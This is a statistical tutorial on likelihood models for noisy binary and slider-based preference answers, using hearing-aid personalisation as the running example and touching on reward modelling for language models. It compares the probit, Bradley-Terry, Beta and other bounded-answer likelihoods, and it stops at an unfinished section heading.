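# Likelihood models for bounded, noisy human answers in preference elicitation

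## Preference answers, hidden utility and the binary noise models

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually because the person cannot describe it outright. Economists, market researchers, hearing clinics and developers of language models all do it, most often by asking which of two options a person prefers. The same person may answer differently when shown the same pair twice, so learning from the answers requires a model of how preferences produce noisy answers. Such models are about a century old for choices between two options. Models for answers that also show how strong the preference is, such as a slider position, are newer, and practice is less settled.

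### Hidden utility

Hearing aids are a good running example because they have many adjustable parameters that are hard to set from a wearer's complaints. The wearer has to put a sound into words, and a clinician has to guess what the words mean. In *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, Nielsen (2015) proposed that the wearer instead listen to two settings, u and v, and report which sounds better. A program uses the answers to estimate how much this wearer likes every possible setting, then picks the next pair to play. In Nielsen's experiments, which adjusted up to four parameters, the program found a setting that wearers significantly preferred within ten to twenty answers. Nielsen chose comparisons over absolute ratings because people find them easier to make consistently. Absolute ratings of sound also need reference recordings to anchor them, which a wearer at home doesn't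 have.

Suppose each setting x has a hidden utility f(x), its value to the wearer, which neither the program nor the wearer can observe directly. An old result in economics supports this assumption. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains, a utility function can represent any preferences that meet two consistency conditions: the person never ranks both v above u and u above v, and if x is not better than z and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Real people break these conditions, so the usual approach is to keep the utility function and add noise to it.

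When a wearer compares u with v, the answer depends on the utility difference, Δ = f(v) − f(u). The answer is binary if the wearer must pick one of the two, and graded if the wearer moves a slider. A graded answer, y, is a number from 0 (full preference for u) through 0.5 (indifference) to 1 (full preference for v).

We can learn f from answers using Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior with a likelihood. The prior is a probability distribution over the utilities before any answers are observed. The likelihood is the probability of an answer as a function of the utilities. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior, the distribution over the utilities given the answers. Most of the modelling judgement goes into the likelihood, because it determines how far one surprising answer should move the estimate.

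### The probit model

The oldest likelihood for binary answers comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he observed that a person "gives different comparative judgments on successive occasions about the same pair of stimuli" and concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a most common value.

In the hearing-aid case, each time the wearer hears setting u the momentary impression is f(u) + e₁, and for v it is f(v) + e₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The wearer picks v whenever its momentary impression is the higher, that is, whenever Δ + e₂ − e₁ > 0. The difference of two independent normal errors is again normal, and the variances add, so e₂ − e₁ has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2σ. The probability that it exceeds −Δ is

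P(v chosen) = Φ(Δ/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probit model. The √2 stands in Thurstone's own simplest case as the factor 1.4142.

For a single judge, Thurstone did not regard normality as an assumption, because he defined the psychological scale as the spacing of the objects that makes the impressions normal. Normality becomes testable with several objects, because one spacing has to produce normal impressions for all of them. He was more cautious about independence. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both objects, while contrast between them can push the impressions apart. With equal standard deviations, a constant correlation r between the errors only multiplies the noise by √(1 − r), so the formula keeps the same form and the fitted σ absorbs the change.

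For example, suppose that σ = 1 and that Δ is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. The wearer picks v with probability 0.76 if Δ = +1 and 0.24 if Δ = −1. One answer for v therefore raises the probability of Δ = +1 from 0.50 to 0.76, and a second raises it to 0.91. If the second answer is u instead, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 0.50.

### The Bradley-Terry model

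The main rival to the probit model gives each option a positive strength and lets v win with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. With each strength written as the exponential of a utility, the share becomes

P(v chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

Benavoli notes that the Bradley-Terry model also follows from noisy utilities when the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, instead of a normal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. In both models, choice probabilities depend only on differences between utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves them unchanged, so absolute utility levels can't be inferred from the answers.

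| Utility difference Δ | Probit model with σ = 1 | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.953 |

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from a difference in units. The Bradley-Terry formula has no σ, so its noise level is built into the scale of the utilities. With σ at about 1.2, the probit curve stays within 0.01 of the Bradley-Terry curve everywhere. The remaining difference is in the tails. At Δ = 6, the probability of choosing the worse option is about 1 in 400 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 1 in 5,000 under the rescaled probit model. A choice against a strong preference is therefore much less likely under the probit model, and it shifts that model's estimates more.

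### A prior over every setting

A hearing aid has far more settings than a wearer could compare, so the prior must link the utilities of settings the wearer has heard to those of settings they have not. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this with a Gaussian process prior, under which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. The mean is zero, and a kernel function gives the covariance between any two options. Their simple example is K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2)·d²), where d is the distance between the two settings and κ > 0 controls how quickly the covariance falls off. The covariance is near 1 for neighbouring settings and near 0 for distant ones. Before any answer, Δ has variance 2 − 2K(u, v), so two almost identical settings are almost certain to be nearly tied. An answer about u and v also shifts the estimates for settings close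 to them. The posterior is proportional to this prior times one probit factor for each comparison, and the modeller does not have to choose a shape for f in advance, such as a line or a single hump.

### Asking how much

Comparisons are popular in hearing research, but they are slow. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (2024) says that hearing-aid studies have used them for nearly half a century, and attributes their popularity to their simplicity and the small load they place on auditory memory. Clinics seldom have time for them. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (2023) reports a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58 percent set noise reduction to the manufacturer's default and 38 percent relied on their own expertise. Each comparison requires careful listening and yields one of two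 possible answers, so a wearer who finds v slightly better and a wearer who finds u unbearable both answer "v".

It is therefore appealing to ask for the degree of preference as well, but researchers long preferred to infer it. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen, 2011) described the traditional view that users "would not be trusted" to quantify something as abstract as a degree of preference. Experimenters instead repeated the same forced choice many times and used the proportion of wins to measure strength. If v wins 76 percent of the time, the probit model puts Δ at about one σ, but twenty repetitions leave a standard error of almost ten percentage points on that proportion. Some studies use far fewer repetitions. In *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes* (2021), listeners compared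 two hearing-aid programs twice and could declare no preference. The researchers coded the same choice on both trials as a strong preference, and one choice plus one "no preference" as a weak one.

Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen proposed treating the slider position as an indirect measurement of how often a person would choose one option over the other, so that one answer of 0.76 replaces a long run of choices. They expected this to speed up learning while keeping the robustness of forced choices, and their simulations supported that expectation. However, people may not be able to give such measurements, since nothing guarantees that 0.76 on a slider corresponds to 76 wins in 100 choices.

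According to Lambert, language model developers often have raters mark their preference on a scale of five or eight levels, but usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta made an exception for Llama 2, using the strength of the preference as a margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the other's. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. This is weak evidence about hearing aids, where the whole data set may be twenty answers from one person, but it shows that the extra information is not always worth the effort.

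### Three kinds of inconsistency

The old distrust runs together several ways in which answers go wrong, and they need different treatment.

Scatter around a stable preference is Thurstone's fluctuation. The wearer has a settled view of both settings, but the impression varies from one listening to the next. Scatter affects binary answers mostly in close comparisons, where a small fluctuation can flip the choice. It affects graded answers in all comparisons; for example, the wearer may set a slider to 0.7 one time and 0.8 the next. Averaging over repetitions reduces scatter. The amount of scatter need not be constant. Nielsen had the impression that wearers judged the first few pairs less consistently than later ones, but the measurements were inconclusive.

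A slip is an answer that has nothing to do with the preference, because the wearer was distracted or moved the slider the wrong way. The chance of a slip does not depend on Δ, so slips are easiest to spot where scatter is least likely to produce an error, in the lopsided comparisons. Researchers on perception call them lapses. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018) treats each response as a draw from one of two distributions, one that depends on the stimulus and one that does not. Applied to the probit model, with a slip rate λ and slips that fall evenly on both options, this gives

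P(v chosen) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·Φ(Δ/(√2σ)).

However large Δ becomes, the probability never rises above 1 − λ/2. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* (2015) assumes a lapse rate λ of 2 percent in detection tasks, which puts the ceiling at 99 percent. Highly trained observers may almost never lapse. A bored hearing-aid wearer could lapse more than 2 percent of the time, and Nielsen saw a few subjects lose interest during long sessions.

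Scale habits are a person's systematic ways of using the scale, such as keeping the slider near the middle or jumping to the ends. In questionnaires, psychologists call these two habits midpoint and extreme response styles. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (2025) cites research that finds such styles stable over time and consistent across the traits that a questionnaire measures. That research concerns rating categories for single statements, so it does not establish that people have the same habits when they use a slider between two sounds, though they might.

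A scale habit can distort a wearer's answers in the same way every time. If a wearer moves the slider only half as far from the middle as the preference warrants, an answer that should be 0.9 becomes 0.7, and a program that converts answers to utilities through Φ then estimates Δ at about 41 percent of its true size. Repeating the question makes this estimate more precise but not more accurate. The estimate still ranks the two settings correctly, which may be enough when the aim is to find one wearer's best setting. Forced choices avoid scale habits because they have no middle to stay near and no ends to jump to. A fair test of whether graded answers are as robust as binary ones therefore has to include scale habits as well as scatter and slips.

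### Why ordinary Gaussian regression fails

A regression with normal errors is an obvious model for graded answers, but it can predict values outside the slider's range. Its simplest form is y = 0.5 + cΔ + e, where c is a positive constant and e is a normal error with the same standard deviation s for every answer. Suppose the wearer answers 0.9 when comparing u with v, and 0.9 again when comparing v with a third setting, w. Utility differences add, so the model predicts 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 for u against w, which is above the slider's maximum of 1.

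A link function, an increasing function that turns Δ into a number between 0 and 1, fixes that part of the problem. With Φ as the link, the same two answers predict 0.995 for the third comparison. The errors are still a problem. If the mean answer is 0.9 and s = 0.15, a normal distribution places about 25 percent of its probability on impossible answers above 1. At a mean of 0.5, less than 0.1 percent falls outside the interval, so the problem is easy to miss in data from close comparisons but serious in data from lopsided ones.

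The constant s is also wrong. Any quantity confined to the interval from 0 to 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). Its standard deviation can reach 0.5 at a mean of 0.5 but cannot exceed 0.1 at a mean of 0.99, so an s of 0.15 is impossible there. Scatter has to shrink as the mean approaches either end. A regression that ignores this fits a compromise value of s that is too small for answers in the middle and too large for answers near the ends. If the true scatter is 0.15 in the middle and 0.03 near an end, a given deviation near the end should count 25 times as much in the sum of squares as the same deviation in the middle, but ordinary regression counts them equally.

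The advantage of normal errors is that, with a Gaussian process prior and a linear relation between y and Δ, the posterior can be computed exactly by matrix algebra. Normal errors may be a reasonable choice for a wearer whose answers all fall between 0.3 and 0.7 with little scatter. But a wearer searching for a good setting will also try some bad ones, and the answers about those pile up near the ends of the slider. Nielsen concluded that bounded answers need a distribution that stays within the bounds, and chose the Beta distribution for graded comparisons.

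## The Beta likelihood for a graded comparison

The Beta distribution is a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, the shapes α and β, pick out one member of the family. Its density at an answer y is

p(y) = y^(α − 1) · (1 − y)^(β − 1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. A large α moves the answers towards 1 and a large β moves them towards 0. No probability falls outside the interval, which removes the first fault of normal errors.

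Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024) describe Beta regression as the dominant likelihood-based approach to bounded data, so much existing work can be reused to model slider answers. The Beta density covers only answers strictly between 0 and 1, so answers at exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment.

### Mean and precision

The shapes are awkward to work with because neither of them is the average answer. Raising α alone changes both the average and the scatter. Ferrari and Cribari-Neto (2004), in *Beta Regression for Modelling Rates and Proportions*, replaced the shapes with the mean, μ = α/(α + β), and a precision parameter equal to the sum α + β. With ν for the precision, the shapes become

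α = νμ and β = ν(1 − μ).

The variance now takes two lines. For any Beta distribution the average of y² is α(α + 1)/((α + β)(α + β + 1)), which becomes μ(νμ + 1)/(ν + 1) after the substitution. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(y) = μ(νμ + 1)/(ν + 1) − μ² = μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1).

The numerator is the largest variance a bounded answer can have at a given mean, and the precision sets the fraction of it that the wearer's answers have, which is one quarter at ν = 3 and one eleventh at ν = 10. Scatter therefore shrinks near the ends of the slider without any extra parameter. At ν = 10 the standard deviation is 0.15 for a mean of 0.5 and 0.03 for a mean of 0.99, the pattern that a regression with constant normal errors could not fit.

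The formula also lets us interpret ν in terms of forced choices. If a wearer chooses v with probability μ, the proportion of wins in n independent forced choices has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. A graded answer with precision ν therefore has the same variance as the proportion of wins in ν + 1 forced choices. At ν = 19, one slider answer estimates μ as precisely as twenty forced choices, provided that slider positions track choice probabilities.

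### From utility difference to answer

What remains is to connect μ to the hidden utilities. In *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes*, Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen took the choice probability of the probit model and used it as the average slider position:

μ = Φ(Δ/(√2σ)).

The likelihood of a graded answer y is then the Beta density with shape parameters νΦ(Δ/(√2σ)) and ν(1 − Φ(Δ/(√2σ))). When two settings have equal utility, the mean answer is 0.5. If the program presents the same pair in the opposite order, Δ changes sign and the two shape parameters swap, so an answer of 0.8 in one order is as likely as 0.2 in the other. The model therefore cannot represent a habit of favouring whichever sound came last. The likelihood of a session is the product of these densities over all comparisons, assuming the answers are independent given the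 utilities.

In the Beta likelihood, σ controls how steeply the average answer rises with the utility difference, whereas in the probit model it is the only source of inconsistent answers. At Δ = 0.3, the average answer is 0.58 if σ = 1 and 0.98 if σ = 0.1. The parameter ν controls the scatter around that average, and Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen interpret it as the consistency with which a person uses the scale. A wearer with a very high ν puts the slider in almost the same place every time, whatever the value of σ.

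The limits of ν make the separate roles of μ and ν clearer. As ν grows without bound, the distribution shrinks to a single point at μ. As ν falls to zero, the answers move to the two ends of the slider, with probability μ at 1 and probability 1 − μ at 0. The wearer is then making forced choices, and the likelihood becomes the probit model. Graded answers from a real wearer should fall between these extremes.

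The 2011 likelihood uses one ν for all comparisons, an assumption statisticians have often relaxed. In *A better lemon squeezer?*, Smithson and Verkuilen modelled the mean and the dispersion of psychological scales separately, which allows people to be more consistent under some conditions than others. For a hearing-aid wearer whose answers become more consistent after the first few pairs, one could write log ν = γ₀ + γ₁t, where t is the number of the comparison and the logarithm keeps ν positive. But twenty answers are enough to estimate even a single ν only roughly, so a second parameter may not be worth adding.

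### Why σ has no value of its own

The utilities enter the likelihood only through the ratio Δ/σ. If we double σ and every utility, the probability of every answer stays the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) makes this point for binary answers. It sets the noise variance to one, because any other value is equivalent to rescaling the preference function. The same argument applies to graded answers.

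In a Gaussian process model, the prior fixes the scale. Let σ_f be the prior standard deviation of the utility of one setting. Only the ratio σ_f/σ matters, so the modeller can fix either number and estimate the other. Chu and Ghahramani's simple kernel has σ_f = 1, which leaves σ to estimate. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen instead held σ at 1 and estimated σ_f in most of their simulations.

A clinician who knows whether wearers tend to have strong or faint preferences about the settings on offer can use that knowledge to choose the ratio σ_f/σ. For two settings so different that their utilities are independent under the prior, the difference Δ has a standard deviation of √2σ_f, so Δ/(√2σ) has a standard deviation of σ_f/σ. If σ_f equals σ, Δ/(√2σ) is a standard normal variable, and passing it through Φ makes the average slider position μ uniform between 0 and 1 before the first comparison. If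 σ_f is twice σ, 52 percent of the average answers lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 1 percent if σ_f is half of σ.

Each wearer's utilities have an arbitrary scale, so comparing their size across wearers is meaningless. A wearer whose estimated utilities range from −3 to 3 does not necessarily care more about sound than one whose utilities range from −1 to 1. The precision ν does not have this problem, because it describes scatter in units of the slider and does not change when the utilities are rescaled.

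### Humps, J-shapes and U-shapes

Near y = 0 the density behaves like y^(α − 1), so it falls to zero there if α is above 1 and rises without limit if α is below 1. β has the same effect near y = 1, so the density can take three shapes.

| Condition | Shape of the density |
|---|---|
| νμ and ν(1 − μ) both above 1 | Hump with a single peak inside the interval |
| One above 1, the other below 1 | J-shape, highest at the end nearer the mean |
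| Both below 1 | U-shape, high at both ends and low between them |

At ν = 2 and μ = 0.5, both shape parameters equal 1 and the density is flat. For any ν above 2, the density has a single interior peak when the average answer lies between 1/ν and 1 − 1/ν, and is J-shaped when the average answer is outside that range. At ν = 10 the range is 0.1 to 0.9, and the average answer reaches one of these limits when the utilities differ by 1.81σ. The corresponding difference is 0.61σ at ν = 3 and 2.59σ at ν = 30.

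A J-shaped density is a sensible description of a lopsided comparison. A wearer who finds u unbearable will usually push the slider all or nearly all the way towards v, and will occasionally stop short. The density is infinite at that end, but this causes no problem for probabilities because the area under the curve is finite.

The odder U-shape occurs only when ν is below 2, and it occurs for every utility difference when ν is below 1. Under it, when two settings are equally good, the average answer is 0.5, but the wearer seldom puts the slider near 0.5 and instead moves it toward one end or the other. Someone who answers like this is using the slider as a pair of buttons. If the fitted ν is below 2, the slider positions probably add little information beyond the choices themselves.

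### A worked case

Suppose Δ = 1 and σ = 1, so v is better by one unit of impression noise. The average answer is then Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The table shows the results for precisions of 3, 10 and 30, the three values Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen used in their simulations. The last column is the probability that the wearer puts the slider on the wrong side of the middle. This is the area under the density from 0 to 0.5, which statistical software can calculate with the Beta distribution function at 0.5.

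| ν | α | β | Standard deviation | Most likely answer | Chance of an answer below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.28 | 0.72 | 0.21 | at the end, 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 7.60 | 2.40 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 22.81 | 7.19 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.15% |

At ν = 3 the density is J-shaped, and about one answer in five is above 0.95, even though the preference is moderate and the mean answer is 0.76. At the higher precisions the density has a single hump, with its peak at (νμ − 1)/(ν − 2), further from 0.5 than the mean, and a long tail that extends below 0.5. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation misses this asymmetry. At ν = 30 it gives a 0.03 percent chance of an answer below 0.5, less than a quarter of the Beta probability.

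The probit model with the same σ gives a 24 percent chance of a wrong forced choice, well above every figure in the last column. This gap arises because σ has the same value in both models but means something different in each, so it is not evidence that people make fewer errors with a slider. Suppose that a wearer with ν = 10, when forced to choose, reports the side on which the slider would have landed. The wearer would err 3.8 percent of the time at Δ = 1, and σ would have to be about 0.4 for a probit model to match that rate. A value of σ estimated from one kind of answer should therefore not be used in a model of the other kind.

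The case also shows how ν determines the weight of an answer. Return to the wearer for whom Δ is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. Reversing the sign of Δ exchanges α and β, so the normalising constant B cancels and the ratio of the two likelihoods is

p(y | Δ = +1)/p(y | Δ = −1) = (y/(1 − y))^(ν(2μ − 1)), with μ = 0.76.

An answer of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability that either setting is better. An answer of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.9 at ν = 3, which raises the probability of Δ = +1 from 0.50 to 0.65, and a ratio of 8.3 at ν = 10, which raises it to 0.89. A forced choice of v raised it to 0.76. Whether a mild graded answer is stronger evidence than a forced choice therefore depends on ν, the wearer's assumed consistency. If ν is set to 10 and the wearer is less consistent than that, a careless answer of 0.4 can favour the wrong setting by about eight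 to one.

### Probit or logit link

The Beta distribution does not require Φ as the link. *Beta Regression in R* (Cribari-Neto and Zeileis, 2010) lists the logit, probit, complementary log-log, log-log and Cauchy links as useful. Two of these are unsuitable for comparisons, where swapping the options should turn an average answer of μ into 1 − μ, so equal utilities should give 0.5. The complementary log-log link gives 0.63 for two equal options and the log-log link gives 0.37, so either one would build in a preference for a position on the slider. The Cauchy link is symmetric but approaches 0 and 1 very slowly, with an average answer of 0.90 at Δ = 3 and only 0.99 at Δ = 30.

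The serious alternative to the probit link is the logit link, μ = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), which is the choice probability of the Bradley-Terry model. Under this link, the odds μ/(1 − μ) equal exp(Δ), so each additional unit of utility multiplies them by about 2.72. Ferrari and Cribari-Neto mention this odds interpretation for their model with the logit link. The table shows the utility difference that corresponds to a given average answer under each link, with σ = 1.2 to make the two scales comparable.

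| Average answer μ | Δ under the probit link (σ = 1.2) | Δ under the logit link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 5.24 | 6.91 |

As with binary answers, the two links differ mainly in the tails. On a slider, the tails are the last hundredth of its length, where a wearer can hardly position the handle deliberately and a small movement corresponds to a large difference in utility. Twenty answers from one person are rarely enough to tell which link fits better.

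Convenience is a fair reason to choose between the probit and logit links. If the program's current uncertainty about Δ is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the probit link gives the average predicted answer exactly, as Φ(m/√(2σ² + s²)), while the logit link needs a numerical approximation. The posterior under a Beta likelihood still has to be approximated, because it has no closed form with either link.

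With both links, the average answer always approaches 0 or 1 as the utility difference grows. A larger σ can represent a wearer who moves the slider cautiously, but no σ can represent one who always keeps it between 0.25 and 0.75, however bad the alternative. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen recognised this problem and suggested a mixture of several probit curves as future work.

The same algebra has a different meaning in the training of language models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) concerns reward models, which score a language model's outputs according to human preferences. It uses a Beta distribution whose mean is the logit link applied to the difference between two scores, with a concentration parameter τ in place of ν. This distribution describes the unknown probability that a person prefers one output, and the observed answer is still binary.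 A high τ means that the reward model has a lot of evidence about that probability, whereas a high ν means that a person repeats a slider position closely. The utilities of a highly consistent wearer can still be very uncertain, as they always are before the first question.

### Rating one option at a time

Some experiments ask people to rate a single sound on a bounded scale and skip the comparison. The same three researchers covered this case in *Bounded Gaussian Process Regression* (2013), for which they also released Matlab code. The utility of the one option replaces the utility difference:

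μ = Φ(f(x)), with α = νμ and β = ν(1 − μ).

The factor √2σ disappears because there is no second impression to subtract, and the prior standard deviation σ_f sets the scale instead. For ratings that run from a to b, Cribari-Neto and Zeileis first replace y with (y − a)/(b − a), so a rating of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes 0.7.

Unlike comparisons, single ratings determine the absolute level of f, because f(x) = 0 means an average rating of 0.5. That level is only as reliable as the wearer's idea of what the middle of the scale means. If that idea drifts during a session, the drift will appear in the model as a change in sound quality. In a graded comparison, the middle of the slider has a meaning the wearer can hear, which is that the two sounds don't differ.

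### Parameter names in software

Existing software packages implement the rating version. In the R package betareg, which Cribari-Neto and Zeileis describe, the precision is called phi and the default link is logit. In GPflow, a Python library for Gaussian processes, the precision is called scale and the default link is probit. GPyTorch, another such library, also has a parameter called scale, but its meaning is slightly different.

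| Software | Name of the precision | Relation to ν | Default link |
|---|---|---|---|
| betareg | phi | phi = ν | logit |
| GPflow | scale | scale = ν | probit |
| GPyTorch | scale | scale = ν − 2 | logit |

GPyTorch's code sets the shapes to α = ms + 1 and β = (1 − m)s + 1, where s is the scale and m, the "mixture", is the output of the link function. The documentation omits the added 1s; without them, s would equal ν and m would equal μ. With them, the shapes sum to s + 2 and the mean is (ms + 1)/(s + 2), which is closer to 0.5 than m is. When s = 8, for instance, m = 0.76 gives an average answer of 0.71, and no utility difference can raise the average above 0.9. Both shapes always exceed 1, so the density is always a hump with its peak at m, never a J or a U.

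This may be a deliberate safeguard against infinite densities, and it does not harm the ranking of options. But it changes the estimates for lopsided comparisons, where the standard form would be J-shaped. Utilities and precisions from GPyTorch are therefore not directly comparable with those from GPflow, even after allowing for the different link.

GPflow uses the standard form but starts with a scale of 1, at which the density is U-shaped for every utility difference. This is a poor description of how most people answer with a slider. The starting value matters little if the program then estimates the scale from plenty of data, but with only a handful of answers, a value nearer 10 is safer. GPflow also accepts a function of the inputs in place of a constant scale, so the precision can vary between comparisons.

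Using either library for comparisons takes one more step. The trick is to treat each pair (u, v) as a single input and to place the Gaussian process on Δ itself. If K is the covariance function of the utilities, the covariance between the differences for two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′) is

K(v, v′) − K(v, u′) − K(u, v′) + K(u, u′).

With this kernel, a likelihood written for single ratings works unchanged for graded comparisons. GPflow's default link is then Φ(Δ), which is equivalent to fixing √2σ at 1 (σ ≈ 0.71), so σ_f determines the strength of the preferences.

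## Other continuous likelihoods and answers at the ends of the scale

Besides using the Beta distribution, a modeller can keep graded answers between 0 and 1 by starting from a normal distribution or from the loss function that machine-learning software applies to binary answers. These alternatives put the noise in different places, which affects how much weight the model gives to an answer near the end of the slider. They also behave differently when a wearer pushes the slider to the very end.

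To keep the formulas short, let m = Δ/(√2σ), so that Φ(m) is the probability of choosing v under the probit model.

### The truncated Gaussian

The simplest repair for normal errors is to cut off the parts of the bell curve that lie outside the interval and rescale the rest. *Bounded Gaussian Process Regression* does this for ratings of single sounds. For a comparison, the density becomes

p(y) = φ((y − M)/s) / (s·[Φ((1 − M)/s) − Φ(−M/s)]), with M = Φ(m),

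where φ is the standard normal density and s is the standard deviation before the cut. The bracket is the share of the original bell curve that lies between 0 and 1. The paper writes ν for 1/s, which is not the precision of the Beta likelihood.

M is the mode, the most likely answer. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen preferred it to the mean because working from the mean requires a numerical search for the matching mode.

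This model assumes that scatter has the same size all along the slider, except where an end cuts it off. The cut removes more of the curve on the side nearer an end, so the mean lies closer to the middle than the mode does. With s = 0.15, the mean is 0.84 for a mode of 0.9 and only 0.88 for a mode of 1. If a wearer's answers about terrible settings average 0.95, s can be at most about 0.06, and the model then applies the same small s to close comparisons.

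### The warped model

Another approach is to stretch the interval onto the whole real line and add normal noise there. With z = Φ⁻¹(y), the model is

z = m + e,

where e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation η. The density of the slider answer itself is

p(y) = φ((z − m)/η) / (η·φ(z)).

The φ(z) in the denominator accounts for the stretching. The original publication of *Bounded Gaussian Process Regression* mistakenly has Φ instead of φ in the corresponding formula for predictions, but the reprint in Nielsen's thesis corrects this. Snelson, Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2003) introduced the general method in *Warped Gaussian Processes* and learned the stretching function from the data, whereas Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen fixed it at Φ⁻¹.

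The warped model adds noise to the wearer's impression before it becomes a slider position, which fits Thurstone's account well. If the wearer perceives the momentary difference Δ + e₂ − e₁, divides it by √2σ and sets the slider to Φ of the result, the answer follows the warped model with η = 1. For any η, the answer falls on v's side of the middle with probability Φ(m/η), so the side chosen follows a probit model exactly. The Beta likelihood does not have this property. However, when η = 1, answers comparing two equally good settings spread evenly over the whole slider, so a wearer who answers at all consistently needs a smaller η.

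The practical attraction is that z is an ordinary regression target, so the model keeps the exact posterior that normal errors allow.

The drawback is that the stretched scale exaggerates small differences near the ends. The answers 0.99 and 0.999 are 0.76 apart on it, as far as 0.5 is from 0.78, although the handle barely moves between them. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, raised two further objections to a similar model that uses the log-odds of y. It cannot be used if y can be exactly 0 or 1, as it was for about 40 percent of the pension plans in their data. It also gives the average of y only with an assumption about the noise. On the stretched scale, the average is Φ(m/√(1 + η²)) if the noise is normal, but this fails if the noise is skewed or varies with Δ.

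### Cross-entropy with a soft target

Software for binary answers usually minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −y·log μ − (1 − y)·log(1 − μ),

where μ is the model's probability of choosing v. For a binary answer this is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Nothing in the formula requires y to be 0 or 1, so one can simply insert a slider position of 0.7. Machine-learning researchers call such a y a soft target or soft label, and they use it in language-model training too.

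Papke and Wooldridge explain why this works for estimating means. The derivative of the negative loss with respect to μ is (y − μ)/(μ(1 − μ)), which averages to zero when μ is the true mean of y, whatever the distribution of y around that mean. Minimising the loss therefore recovers the mean, given enough data and the right link function, even when some answers are exactly 0 or 1.

The loss does not account for how consistent the wearer is. It gives every slider answer the weight of one forced choice, although an answer with precision ν is worth ν + 1 of them. In ordinary regression this matters little, because one can correct the standard errors afterwards, as Papke and Wooldridge do. With a Gaussian process prior, the weight also affects the estimates, because underweighting the answers gives the prior more influence and shrinks the utilities towards zero. Multiplying the loss by ν + 1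 is a reasonable remedy. It treats an answer y as (ν + 1)y wins in ν + 1 forced choices, and it assumes the same relation between mean and variance as the Beta likelihood.

### The continuous Bernoulli

Cross-entropy does not correspond to a probability density on the interval. Reversing the sign of the loss and taking the exponential gives μ^y·(1 − μ)^(1 − y), and the area under this curve from 0 to 1 is

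(2μ − 1)/log(μ/(1 − μ)).

The area is 0.50 at μ = 0.5, 0.45 at μ = 0.76 and 0.21 at μ = 0.99, when it should always be 1. One therefore can't simulate slider answers from the loss or compare its fit with that of a Beta likelihood. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, divided by the area to get a proper density:

p(y) = C(λ)·λ^y·(1 − λ)^(1 − y), with C(λ) = log(λ/(1 − λ))/(2λ − 1) and C(0.5) = 2.

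The parameter is now written λ because it is no longer the mean. The mean answer is 0.59 when λ = 0.76 and 0.79 when λ = 0.99.

With the logit link, the density simplifies to Δ·exp(Δy)/(exp(Δ) − 1), an exponential curve that rises towards the preferred option and is flat when Δ = 0. It never peaks inside the interval and has no parameter for consistency, so it does not match a wearer who sets the slider to 0.7 one time and 0.8 the next. Normalising the loss therefore gives a valid density but a poor model of slider answers.

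Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham designed the continuous Bernoulli for a different use, modelling the grey levels of pixels in variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to generate images. On handwritten digits, including C raised their lower bound on the log-likelihood by about 300. On small colour photographs, a Beta likelihood did better, with a bound of 3,121 compared with 1,007 for the continuous Bernoulli. Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues (2020), in *Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss*, had mixed results with a version for more than two categories. It raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 87.0 to 87.6 percent, but cut the average score of a program playing the video game Pong from 20.9 to 8.8. They traced the failure to the normalising constant, which is numerically unstable when all the categories are about equally likely. Preference sessions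 produce many near-ties, so a program that uses the continuous Bernoulli should replace C with a series approximation near λ = 0.5, as Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham did.

### A comparison on hearing-aid ratings

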